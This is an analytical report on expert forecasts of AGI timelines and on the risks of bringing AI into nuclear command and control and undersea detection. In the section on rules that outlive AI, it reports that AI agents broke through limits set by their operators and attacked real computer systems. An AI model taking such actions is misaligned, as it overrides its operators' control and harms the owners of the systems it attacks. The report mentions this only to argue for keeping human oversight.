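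The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. That figure should not be used as the chance of rapid progress. The institute defended the design because a forecast of a future vote can be scored, unlike a private opinion. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the organisers could also have asked for the panellists' own probabilities.

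Critics also complained that even the slow scenario required so much that offering it as the slowest option would push answers towards fast progress. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Judging by METR's tests, AI had probably met the programming condition by late 2026, but robots were still struggling with dishes. The scenario was therefore a less extreme minimum for software than the critics supposed, though their complaint was reasonable for robots.

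These objections concern one of the 18 questions in LEAP's first three surveys. The AGI question is clearer because it asks for a probability, though it still depends on how generously the panel judges AI at the time.

### Definition, sample and belief

Other groups give much earlier dates than LEAP. In a survey of 111 US security practitioners, the median date for AGI was 2032. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate of a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026).

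Some of the difference comes from definitions. By "minimal AGI", Legg means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. A system could meet that standard but fall short of LEAP's because it was worse than a good lawyer at law and a good accountant at accounting. It could also be too expensive to replace either professional. Someone could therefore agree with Legg about 2028 and still expect LEAP's AGI in the 2030s, and HLMI even later because it includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

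Definitions in other surveys vary just as much. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe another definition, which scores AI on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but GPT-5 had serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory, and those may not improve at the average rate.

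Surveys that use the same definition can still produce different dates because they sample different people. Epoch AI reports that in the AI Digest survey for 2025, which used the HLMI wording, half of respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. Some of that 17-year difference reflects a year of progress between the surveys, but most of it probably comes from who answered, since the AI Digest survey attracted people who already expected fast progress.

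Forecasts also vary with respondents' backgrounds within a single survey. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Profession seems to matter less. In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, despite the common belief that economists are sceptical and company employees optimistic.

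People who share a definition and a profession still hold different beliefs. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total spread in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Getting all the experts to agree on a middle estimate would therefore remove only about half of the spread.

A central disagreement is whether existing methods are enough to produce human-level AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, so human-level AI needs a different design. In 2024 he expected reaching it to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

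Events in 2026 have weakened LeCun's case without settling it. A language model that can steer a simulated humanoid through most of its tests has at least some ability to plan physical actions. But the same models could not get laundry into a washing machine, so LeCun could reasonably reply that they have learned a limited substitute for understanding.

The security practitioners' date is the hardest to break down in this way because they did not answer LEAP's question. The 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 could reflect a looser definition of AGI, a different group of people or a real expectation of faster progress.

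### The record of old predictions

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor reputation, largely because of early optimists such as Herbert Simon. Surveys give a more mixed picture. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects several, including a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from about 1972. Asked how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence, 1% said ten years, 17% twenty, 19% fifty and 25% more than fifty. The published shares add up to only 62%. The ten- and twenty-year predictions were wrong, and the fifty-year prediction expired in about 2022, before AI met any of the stricter definitions of human-level AI.

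At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of participants said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. So experts have not always been optimists, though it is too early to score the first prediction and impossible to ever confirm the second.

Müller and Bostrom also ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, with 170 responses. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The table compares their result with other estimates.

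| Date | Forecasters | Target | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 conference participants | human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | four groups of AI specialists | most professions, typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| 2020 | Metaculus users | AGI, by the site's criteria | about 2070 | 50 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
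| 2023 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| early 2026 | Metaculus users | AGI, by the site's criteria | about 2033 | 7 |
| spring 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

People often say that human-level AI is always 20 or 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis of a small dataset in which most predictions were 15 to 25 years ahead. The waits in the table range from 7 to 50 years. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' predicted date moved only one year earlier, so the wait shrank by seven years in six. That is about what we should expect if they learned little that changed their minds. After 2022, the wait shrank much faster.

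The targets differ too much for the table to show a clean trend. The jump from 2040 to 2061 between the second and third rows may be due entirely to the change from "most professions" to "every task". The Metaculus figures are more comparable with each other, and their expected date moved 37 years earlier in about six years. This could mean that forecasters were far too cautious in 2020 or that they are overreacting now.

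### Why the forecasts are hard to check

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened, but Legg's forecast offers a partial test at the end of 2027. Suppose a typical LEAP expert would give "minimal AGI" a 10% chance by then, compared with Legg's 65%. Legg's credibility relative to the expert's should rise 6.5-fold if it arrives (0.65/0.10) and fall by a factor of about 2.6 if it doesn't (0.90/0.35). Either result would be useful evidence only if people agreed on whether minimal AGI had arrived.

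LEAP, the XPT and Metaculus use different criteria to decide whether human-level AI has arrived, and the results might well not agree. LEAP will leave the decision to its panel. The XPT's organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Metaculus uses a list of specific tests, which AI could pass years before it convinced Bostrom or a majority of LEAP's panel.

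So far, accuracy on easier questions hasn't helped identify which forecasters to trust on harder ones. The XPT found almost no link between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk, and in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI early predicted the next year's progress about as well as those who expected it late.

Epoch AI gives a good reason for the second result. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ greatly on when AGI will arrive. They disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean, not about how fast the scores will rise, so even if both predicted next year's scores perfectly, they wouldn't learn which of them is right.

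### Will AI speed up its own research?

The dates depend heavily on whether AI will accelerate AI research. If better AI does more of the research that improves AI, progress could keep speeding up, and forecasts that extend past trends would give dates that are far too late. Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. According to AI Impacts, 29% of the 299 people who answered in 2023 thought the argument was likely to be broadly right, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely. The median answer was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, despite rapid progress in AI over that period.

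The sceptics' best argument is that AI can't speed up some steps in research, such as running experiments that need computing time or building factories for new chips. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). AI would have to do two-thirds of the work to triple the pace and nine-tenths to make it ten times faster. Believers reply that AI could also design better experiments and waste fewer of them, which would shorten the slow steps too.

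Sarma and colleagues add that if each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may have to do more of the research just to keep progress at its current pace. The rising success rate of OpenAI's research agents is therefore not enough to tell whether the field is accelerating.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on this dispute with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, measured by *effective compute*, which combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

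The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. The median expert gave such an acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

METR also asked how the estimates would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. So most of the disagreement on this question would disappear if AI passed a test that people can describe in advance. High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have persuaded almost no one, because many participants already expected them.

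The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' all below 0.5%, and the gap remained even when both groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts tended to assume that such an acceleration meant AGI, while the superforecasters were divided on this and doubted that AGI would overcome physical limits so quickly. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the pilot is better evidence of what people disagree about than of the chance of acceleration.

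### Do early milestones mean early AGI?

High scores on MATH, Olympiad gold and the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem all came years before forecasters expected. This suggests that their dates for AGI are also too late. The same people often make both kinds of forecast, and if they misjudge how fast AI improves, the mistake should affect both.

Adjusting an AGI forecast for past errors gives very different dates depending on the milestone used. The 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it took three. If LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI shrank in the same proportion, AGI would arrive in about 2029. The XPT's experts expected Olympiad gold in eight years and it took three, which would put AGI in 2035. In 2016, researchers expected laundry-folding robots in six years, but more than ten have passed. Lengthening LEAP's wait in that proportion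 would put AGI after 2065. The laundry forecast is a fair guide to HLMI but a poor one to LEAP's AGI, whose definition excludes physical work.

The weakest premise of the argument from milestones is that the work remaining before AGI resembles the work AI has already mastered. The capabilities that arrived earliest were in tasks where a program can check the answer. To meet LEAP's definition, an AI must also manage people, negotiate and decide which problems deserve attention, and AI has mostly done badly in the 2026 tests of such open-ended work. People who expect AI to automate AI research can reply that much of that research is code that a program can check, and that the resulting systems might then learn the rest. The argument from milestones therefore can't settle the dispute about research feedback, because it depends on which side of that dispute is right.

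A more careful approach is to estimate how much more likely a milestone is if AGI is near than if it is far away. Paul Christiano thought a full win at the Olympiad might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Doubling the odds for every date in LEAP's forecast would raise the chance of AGI by 2050 from 40% to 57% and move the year by which AGI is 50% likely from about 2057 to about 2047.

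That is a substantial change, but repeating it for every surprise would be a mistake. Treating three results as independent would multiply the odds by eight and put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 67%. Many of the results share a common cause, better language models, so the true adjustment is much smaller. The LEAP experts also already knew about Olympiad gold when they answered in the spring of 2026, so only later surprises, such as that autumn's mathematical proofs, are a reason to move their date. Those proofs are an unusually strong reason because so few people expected them so soon.

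The panellists have changed their forecasts only modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their answers on a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that.

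The most common answer changed more clearly. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common answer among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8. This scale measures AI's effect on society, so a panellist who expected institutions to adopt AGI slowly could forecast its arrival ten years earlier than before and still give the same answer.

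## Letting AI into nuclear command and control

To decide how far to let AI into its nuclear command system, a government needs to know which jobs AI can do, how reliably it can do them, and whether the answers will still hold when new equipment enters service. It does not need to know when AGI will arrive. The first three questions are hard to answer because AI has often gained an ability earlier than experts expected but has sometimes taken years longer than expected to become dependable.

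### What the system does

*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, communication links and people that a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes the American network as more than 200 separate programmes controlling over 3,700 weapons. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

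NC3 has five main functions, and AI could play a part in each:

| Function | What it involves | A possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | detecting launches, judging threats, tracking forces | combining satellite and radar data |
| Planning | preparing options for leaders, before or during a crisis | drafting and checking plans |
| Decision-making | leaders confer and choose | summarising events or giving advice |
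| Force management | maintaining weapons, training crews, dispersing forces | predicting which parts will fail |
| Force direction | sending orders to the forces | rerouting messages when a link fails |

The US already uses AI in its nuclear systems, mainly for early warning and signal processing. Much of it is older AI that follows rules people wrote, for example to merge data from several command centres. Machine-learning systems instead learn patterns from examples, and could pick out missile launchers in satellite images or odd readings in warning data. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the US is probably exploring such systems. Public reporting doesn't show whether any part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) uses generative AI, which produces text or images.

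### Three meetings and a survey

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, held a workshop on AI in nuclear command, control and communications on 27 February 2025. The 30 participants came from government, universities, think tanks and charitable funders. They thought AI most useful where the stakes are low, real data is plentiful and a person can check the result. Maintenance meets all three conditions, since parts wear out often enough for a model to learn the signs. Advice on how an enemy would react to a nuclear strike has high stakes and little real data behind it, and a person can't check whether it is right.

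The participants knew of no agreed American method for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or for comparing it with a simpler change. Supporters often say AI would give the president more time to decide. A change in doctrine might do the same with less risk. Some participants feared fast analysis would instead push leaders to decide sooner.

A second meeting, on 10 February 2026, drew more than 60 people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants saw fairly low risk in using AI for weapons research and potentially extreme risk in using it to support decisions. One panellist argued that slowness is valuable in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. Participants also said that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, and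 that AI developers don't know enough about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in them.

Between those two meetings, on 10 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology gathered more than 60 officials, technical experts and campaigners to consider the next five years. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes the exercise and the questions it raised, but reports no conclusions. Participants explored four imagined worlds that differed in how much AI states put into NC3 and how well international rules governed it. In the calmest world with a lot of AI, governments agreed on rules only after AI errors had nearly led to nuclear use in Ukraine and Taiwan. The organisers did not treat AI's future ability as one of their main uncertainties, although forecasters have often been wrong about it by years.

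The institute's 2026 survey covered 111 American practitioners, 87% of whom had worked in government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional contacts and referrals from those contacts, so the percentages describe a convenience sample, not the whole profession. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the survey and for both of the federation's meetings. It has called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The events may have attracted people who were already worried, though the funding doesn't make their answers wrong.

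Forty-two respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in weapons of mass destruction, answered the nuclear questions. Half found the use of AI in NC3 concerning, 21% were positive and 29% were neutral or had mixed views. When asked for the three biggest risks, 62% named erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations, and 62% named *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. 72% supported confidence-building measures, such as telling rivals how a system works so that they don't assume the worst.

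In reply to an open question, respondents most often said that their own community underestimates the pace of AI. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no percentage for this view. The view fits the forecasting record, but 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so many were probably describing their colleagues, not themselves.

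Some respondents added that leaders overestimate what current AI can do and how easily it would fit into military equipment. A single planner could overestimate how reliable today's AI is and also expect future AI to be much the same. That planner would adopt AI too early, under rules that soon go out of date.

### Why a very accurate system gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a warning system assesses 1,000 harmless signals a year, such as satellite launches and glints of sunlight. It correctly dismisses 99.9% of them, and it would recognise 99.9% of real attacks. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average. Over that time, the system would assess a million harmless signals and raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true alarm. Any given alarm would have only about a 0.1% chance of being real, even though the system is 99.9% accurate.

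In general, the chance that an alarm is real is *ad*/(*ad* + *nf*), where *a* is the chance of an attack in some period, *d* is the share of attacks the system detects, *n* is the number of harmless signals in the period, and *f* is the share of those it mistakes for an attack. The table applies this to an average year and to one week of a severe crisis, with a 1% chance of attack and 20 harmless signals.

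| Harmless signals mistaken for an attack | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance an alarm is real, average year | Chance an alarm is real, crisis week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% | 99.8% |

The crisis column provides a good argument for better AI. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm that leaders receive in a crisis could go from probably false to almost certainly true.

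But the 98% is right only if the false-alarm rate stays the same during the crisis. It could rise, because rival forces would be moving in unusual ways and someone might be jamming or deceiving the sensors. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that there is little data for training or testing AI in NC3, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. If its false-alarm rate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, leaders would believe an alarm was 98% likely to be real when the true probability was 33%.

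Testing could not quickly show that an AI warning system rarely raises false alarms. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need the system to assess about 300,000 harmless signals without a false alarm, which would take about 300 years at 1,000 signals a year. They could use simulated signals instead, but only if those resembled the signals of a real crisis, which nobody can be sure of in advance.

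Adding a second sensor reduces false alarms more than any plausible improvement to the first. If satellites and ground radar each mistake one harmless signal in 1,000 for an attack, and their mistakes are independent, they will both mistake the same signal only once in a million. Engineers could lose most of this benefit by having one AI model interpret both sets of data, because a flaw in the model could then produce the same mistake twice. One of the survey's respondents worried that AI would become "a single point of failure in warning".

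### What Petrov added

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, could not launch anything himself, but his superiors depended on his report. He told them it was a false alarm, although he wasn't certain. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

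Petrov doubted the alarm for several reasons. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust such a new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The effect of the first reason can be estimated using the alarm from the crisis week, which had a 33% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 2. If one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly every false alarm would show only a few, those odds fall to 1 to 100, or a chance of about 1%.

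An AI system could do this calculation too, if someone gave it the same facts. Petrov's contribution was to use evidence that the satellite system did not use. His argument that a real attack would involve many more missiles would have misled American officers in November 1979, when training data in a live computer made their screens show a massive Soviet attack. They found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly. A human check therefore depends on people having independent evidence and enough time to look at it. Two successes also can't show how often officers would judge a warning correctly.

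Better AI could weaken the human check. If the imaginary system makes one mistake per 1,000 signals, it gives a false alarm about once a year, so its operators learn to doubt it. At one mistake per 100,000, it gives one false alarm a century, and most officers would retire without seeing any. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because they were new. An officer who had seen an AI system be right for twenty years would find it much harder to overrule.

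Suppose officers catch nine in ten false alarms from the older system but only half of those from the newer one, because they trust it more. The newer system would then have to produce a fifth as many false alarms for the same number to get past the officers. The Federation of American Scientists cites considerable research showing that people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to, and warns that their skills may fade as they rely on it. Regular drills with realistic false alarms could keep officers in practice, but might also teach them to assume that a real warning is a drill.

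### Rules that outlive the AI they were written for

A forecasting error matters here because officials write NC3's rules for AI years before the equipment is in use. Participants in the 2025 workshop described AI as relatively immature. The workshop's background paper cited OpenAI's o-series models, then the best reasoning systems, as an example of recent progress. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken through limits set by their operators and attacked real computer systems.

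Suppose a rule from early 2025 let a language model summarise intelligence reports for commanders because an officer could compare each summary with the originals. By late 2026, a newer model doing the same job might search databases, run other programs and work for hours before producing a page of text. The rule would still permit this because the model was still writing summaries, but no officer could check everything it had read or left out.

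Reviewing the rules regularly would help, but officials have to choose how often. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold between reviews two years apart. If it doubles every four months, as it roughly did in 2025 and 2026, it grows 64-fold. These rates come from METR's tests and may not hold for real work, but if officials planned for the slower rate and the faster one held, AI would be far more capable by the next review than they had allowed for.

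Overestimating AI's progress is just as dangerous as underestimating it. AI's early success in mathematics doesn't mean that near-perfect warning systems will also arrive early. A proof checker can verify answers in mathematics, but no program can do the same for a warning system, and developers have no recordings of a nuclear attack to train it on. Warning is more like driving, where rare situations matter most. A planner who overlooks these differences might cut the staff who check the warning systems.

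Some rules depend less on forecasts of AI capabilities. Participants in the federation's 2025 workshop were less worried about AI output that people can check without time pressure than about output meant to prompt a quick decision. Distinguishing between the two will make sense for any future model, and so will requiring that the officers and the AI be tested together, and tested again whenever the model changes. A rule that bans "generative AI" and allows "predictive AI" is more likely to become outdated, because the two are already merging.

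The United States has limited time to build such requirements into its equipment. It expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over ten years operating, maintaining and modernising its nuclear forces. Updating NC3 is a major part of that work, and in early 2025 the Federation of American Scientists described the update as still at a fairly early stage. While a system is still being designed, engineers can easily plan for officers to see the original sensor data, or for a command centre to keep working with its AI switched off. Adding either feature to a finished system could take years.

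### Will old equipment and caution keep AI out?

Some participants with government experience told the 2025 workshop that AI would enter NC3 slowly, however fast it improved. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. Military technology start-ups have raised a lot of money but have few finished products, and they can't sell much until Congress pays for it. Officials are also unwilling to take risks with nuclear weapons, and national leaders tend to be older and may trust AI less. If they are right, an error of a few years in forecasting AI matters little, because the equipment will arrive even later.

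The argument is convincing for launch orders but weaker for the information that leaders receive before they give one. Training, war games and intelligence analysis are adjacent to NC3 and can adopt AI much sooner. Suppose an intelligence agency's AI wrongly concludes that a rival is preparing to strike, and leaders come to believe that the chance of attack this week is 1%. The alarm in the earlier example would then seem 33% likely to be real instead of 0.1%, even though nobody had changed the warning system.

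Caution may not last either. Other participants at the workshop said leaders are often more willing to accept AI than their subordinates are. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A presidential memorandum in June directed the Pentagon to get the most advanced models to intelligence analysts and troops faster. Both documents concern military AI in general, not nuclear weapons, but intelligence analysts help shape what a president believes in a crisis.

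American caution is also weak evidence of what other countries will do. Several survey respondents feared that a weaker nuclear state would build a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the leadership, and that the system would malfunction. Such a state has the strongest motive to automate, because it has the least confidence that its weapons and leaders would survive a first strike.

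Keeping AI out completely would also have drawbacks. AI can predict when equipment will fail, find flaws in software before an attacker does, and help inspectors check that states are keeping to arms-control agreements. The nuclear respondents saw help with inspections as AI's clearest benefit. AI could also be used only to look for reasons to doubt an alarm, as Petrov did. Its mistakes would then delay a response instead of starting a war, although a government that expected to lose its weapons in the first half-hour might not accept the delay.

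### What governments have promised

Four of the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have said publicly that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the US and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both statements but none from Russia.

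That resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of NC3, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and is not legally binding. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS reports the reasons that the five recognised nuclear states gave:

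| State | Public promise | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | against | text leaves out AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| China | human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | abstained | similar to the other nuclear states' |
| France | human control of informing and carrying out decisions | against | text leaves out AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
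| United Kingdom | human control of informing and carrying out decisions | against | text leaves out AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | no comparable statement | against | nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first |

The resolution demands human oversight of the whole NC3 system, which is much more than the US and China had promised, and four of the five governments objected to its wording or to what it left out. The votes therefore don't show that these governments want machines to launch weapons. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. In October 2026, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was starting a wider effort on military AI.

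American law has moved in the same direction. A defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter text that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the committee left out a senator's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. The launch ban is close to what practitioners want, since 96% of the survey's respondents said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

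A promise to leave the final decision to humans is the easiest to make and probably the least likely to be tested, because hardly anyone proposes to let AI make that decision. AI could interpret the sensor data, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft three options, and a president could then have six minutes to choose one. The president would be in control as the US and China use the phrase, but might have less chance than Petrov had to discover that the alarm was false. The French and British wording also covers the earlier steps, but neither version specifies how much time or independent evidence a leader must have. Governments also keep their NC3 systems secret, so rivals cannot check whether they are keeping the promise.

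## Planning nuclear forces that must last for decades

Officials can revise the rules for AI in nuclear command systems every year or two, but a navy that orders a missile submarine now will depend on it for more than forty years. The submarine no longer works as a deterrent once a rival can find it. AI solved a famous mathematical problem about eleven years before the date by which experts had given it a 50 percent chance of doing so. If advances in undersea detection came similarly early, a government would have a fleet that rivals could find and that it could not replace quickly.

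### Why states hide their weapons

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. If two rivals both have it, neither can expect to gain by attacking first. This capability depends on how many weapons would survive the attack, so a small hidden force can deter better than a large exposed one.

Missile silos stay in one place, and rivals know where they are. In the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn explain that accurate missiles long ago made silos vulnerable, so governments turned to submarines and mobile launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's judgement in 2018 that American missile submarines on patrol were "virtually undetectable". The Pentagon also promised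 to hedge against better ways of finding them.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why submarines are hard to find. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater because neither crew heard the other.

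Britain's nuclear force relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which crews hide under bridges or netting and move at night or under cloud. An attacker would have to find all the trucks at about the same time, deep inside enemy territory.

### A century of progress by 2040

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Its example is the Columbia class, the twelve submarines the US Navy is buying to replace its ageing Ohio class.

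The first eight boats should arrive one a year from 2029 to 2036, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy goes All In on Submarines in Released Shipbuilding Plan*. At that pace the twelfth would arrive in 2040. The defence website 19FortyFive gives each boat a service life of 42 years, so the first would retire in about 2071 and the last in about 2082.

If progress ran at ten times the old pace, the ten years from 2030 to 2040 would bring a hundred years of progress. Sensing technology in 2040 would be what planners had expected for 2130, 48 years after the last boat retires, so Pruet and colleagues' figure of fifty years is about right. The technology that planners had expected for 2082 would arrive in early 2035, five years before the last boat enters service.

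The result depends on the tenfold assumption. A new detection system requires theory and design, but also parts, sea trials and production. As in AI research, the steps that AI can't speed up limit the overall gain. The table shows how much they limit it, assuming AI does all the thinking instantly.

| Share of time spent on thinking | Speed-up | Sensing in 2040 matches what planners expected for | Sensing expected for 2082 arrives in |
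|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 2043 | 2069 |
| 50% | 2 times | 2050 | 2056 |
| 75% | 4 times | 2070 | 2043 |
| 90% | 10 times | 2130 | 2035 |

Nobody seems to have measured this share for undersea sensing. Ninety per cent looks too high for equipment that engineers must test in the ocean, although AI could also shorten the physical work by choosing better experiments. But even if the pace of progress only doubled, the last submarine would face the technology expected for its final year after only 16 years of service.

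Pruet and colleagues report wide disagreement about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that AI could even slow science down if good predictions from wrong theories let researchers keep those theories longer. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are only weak evidence for the optimistic view, because a computer can check a proof but can't check how a sensor will behave in the Atlantic.

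### Better sensors and more of them

Physics limits how much a better sensor helps. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but at a distance the disturbance weakens with the cube of the range. A sensor a thousand times as sensitive would therefore detect the hull only ten times as far away, or less if it also picked up more natural noise.

Ten times the sensor range would still be a very large gain. To watch ten million square miles of ocean, a navy would need about 3.2 million sensors that each reach one mile in every direction. If they reached ten miles, it would need about 32,000, which is a large but imaginable project. Pruet and colleagues note that superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors but need deep cooling. If AI helped chemists find a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, navies could use such sensors far more widely. Nobody had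 confirmed such a breakthrough when their paper came out in February 2026.

Somebody would still have to build the sensors, power them and protect them in waters that a rival patrols. Software that combines data from existing sensors avoids most of this work, so it could improve almost as fast as AI itself. A navy also knows where its own submarines are and can check whether the software finds them, an advantage that warning systems lack. But a rival's boats sound different and their crews use different tactics.

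The fastest improvements may therefore be the hardest for a rival to notice. Satellites can photograph a new missile base, but they can't show that an intelligence agency has begun to extract more information from recordings it already had.

A century of progress would not necessarily make the oceans transparent. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next twenty years and beyond. Submarine designers can use AI too, but they can improve a boat already at sea much less than one still being designed.

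### Could an AI lead break deterrence?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the expense of defeating second-strike forces has protected them more than physical limits have. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos, prevent a launch on warning, and intercept any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford such an attack, while its rival would still pay the old prices for countermeasures.

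To find submarines, he proposes large groups of radar satellites that look for surface wakes. Satellites with lasers would search the top 200 metres of water in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. The same radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers.

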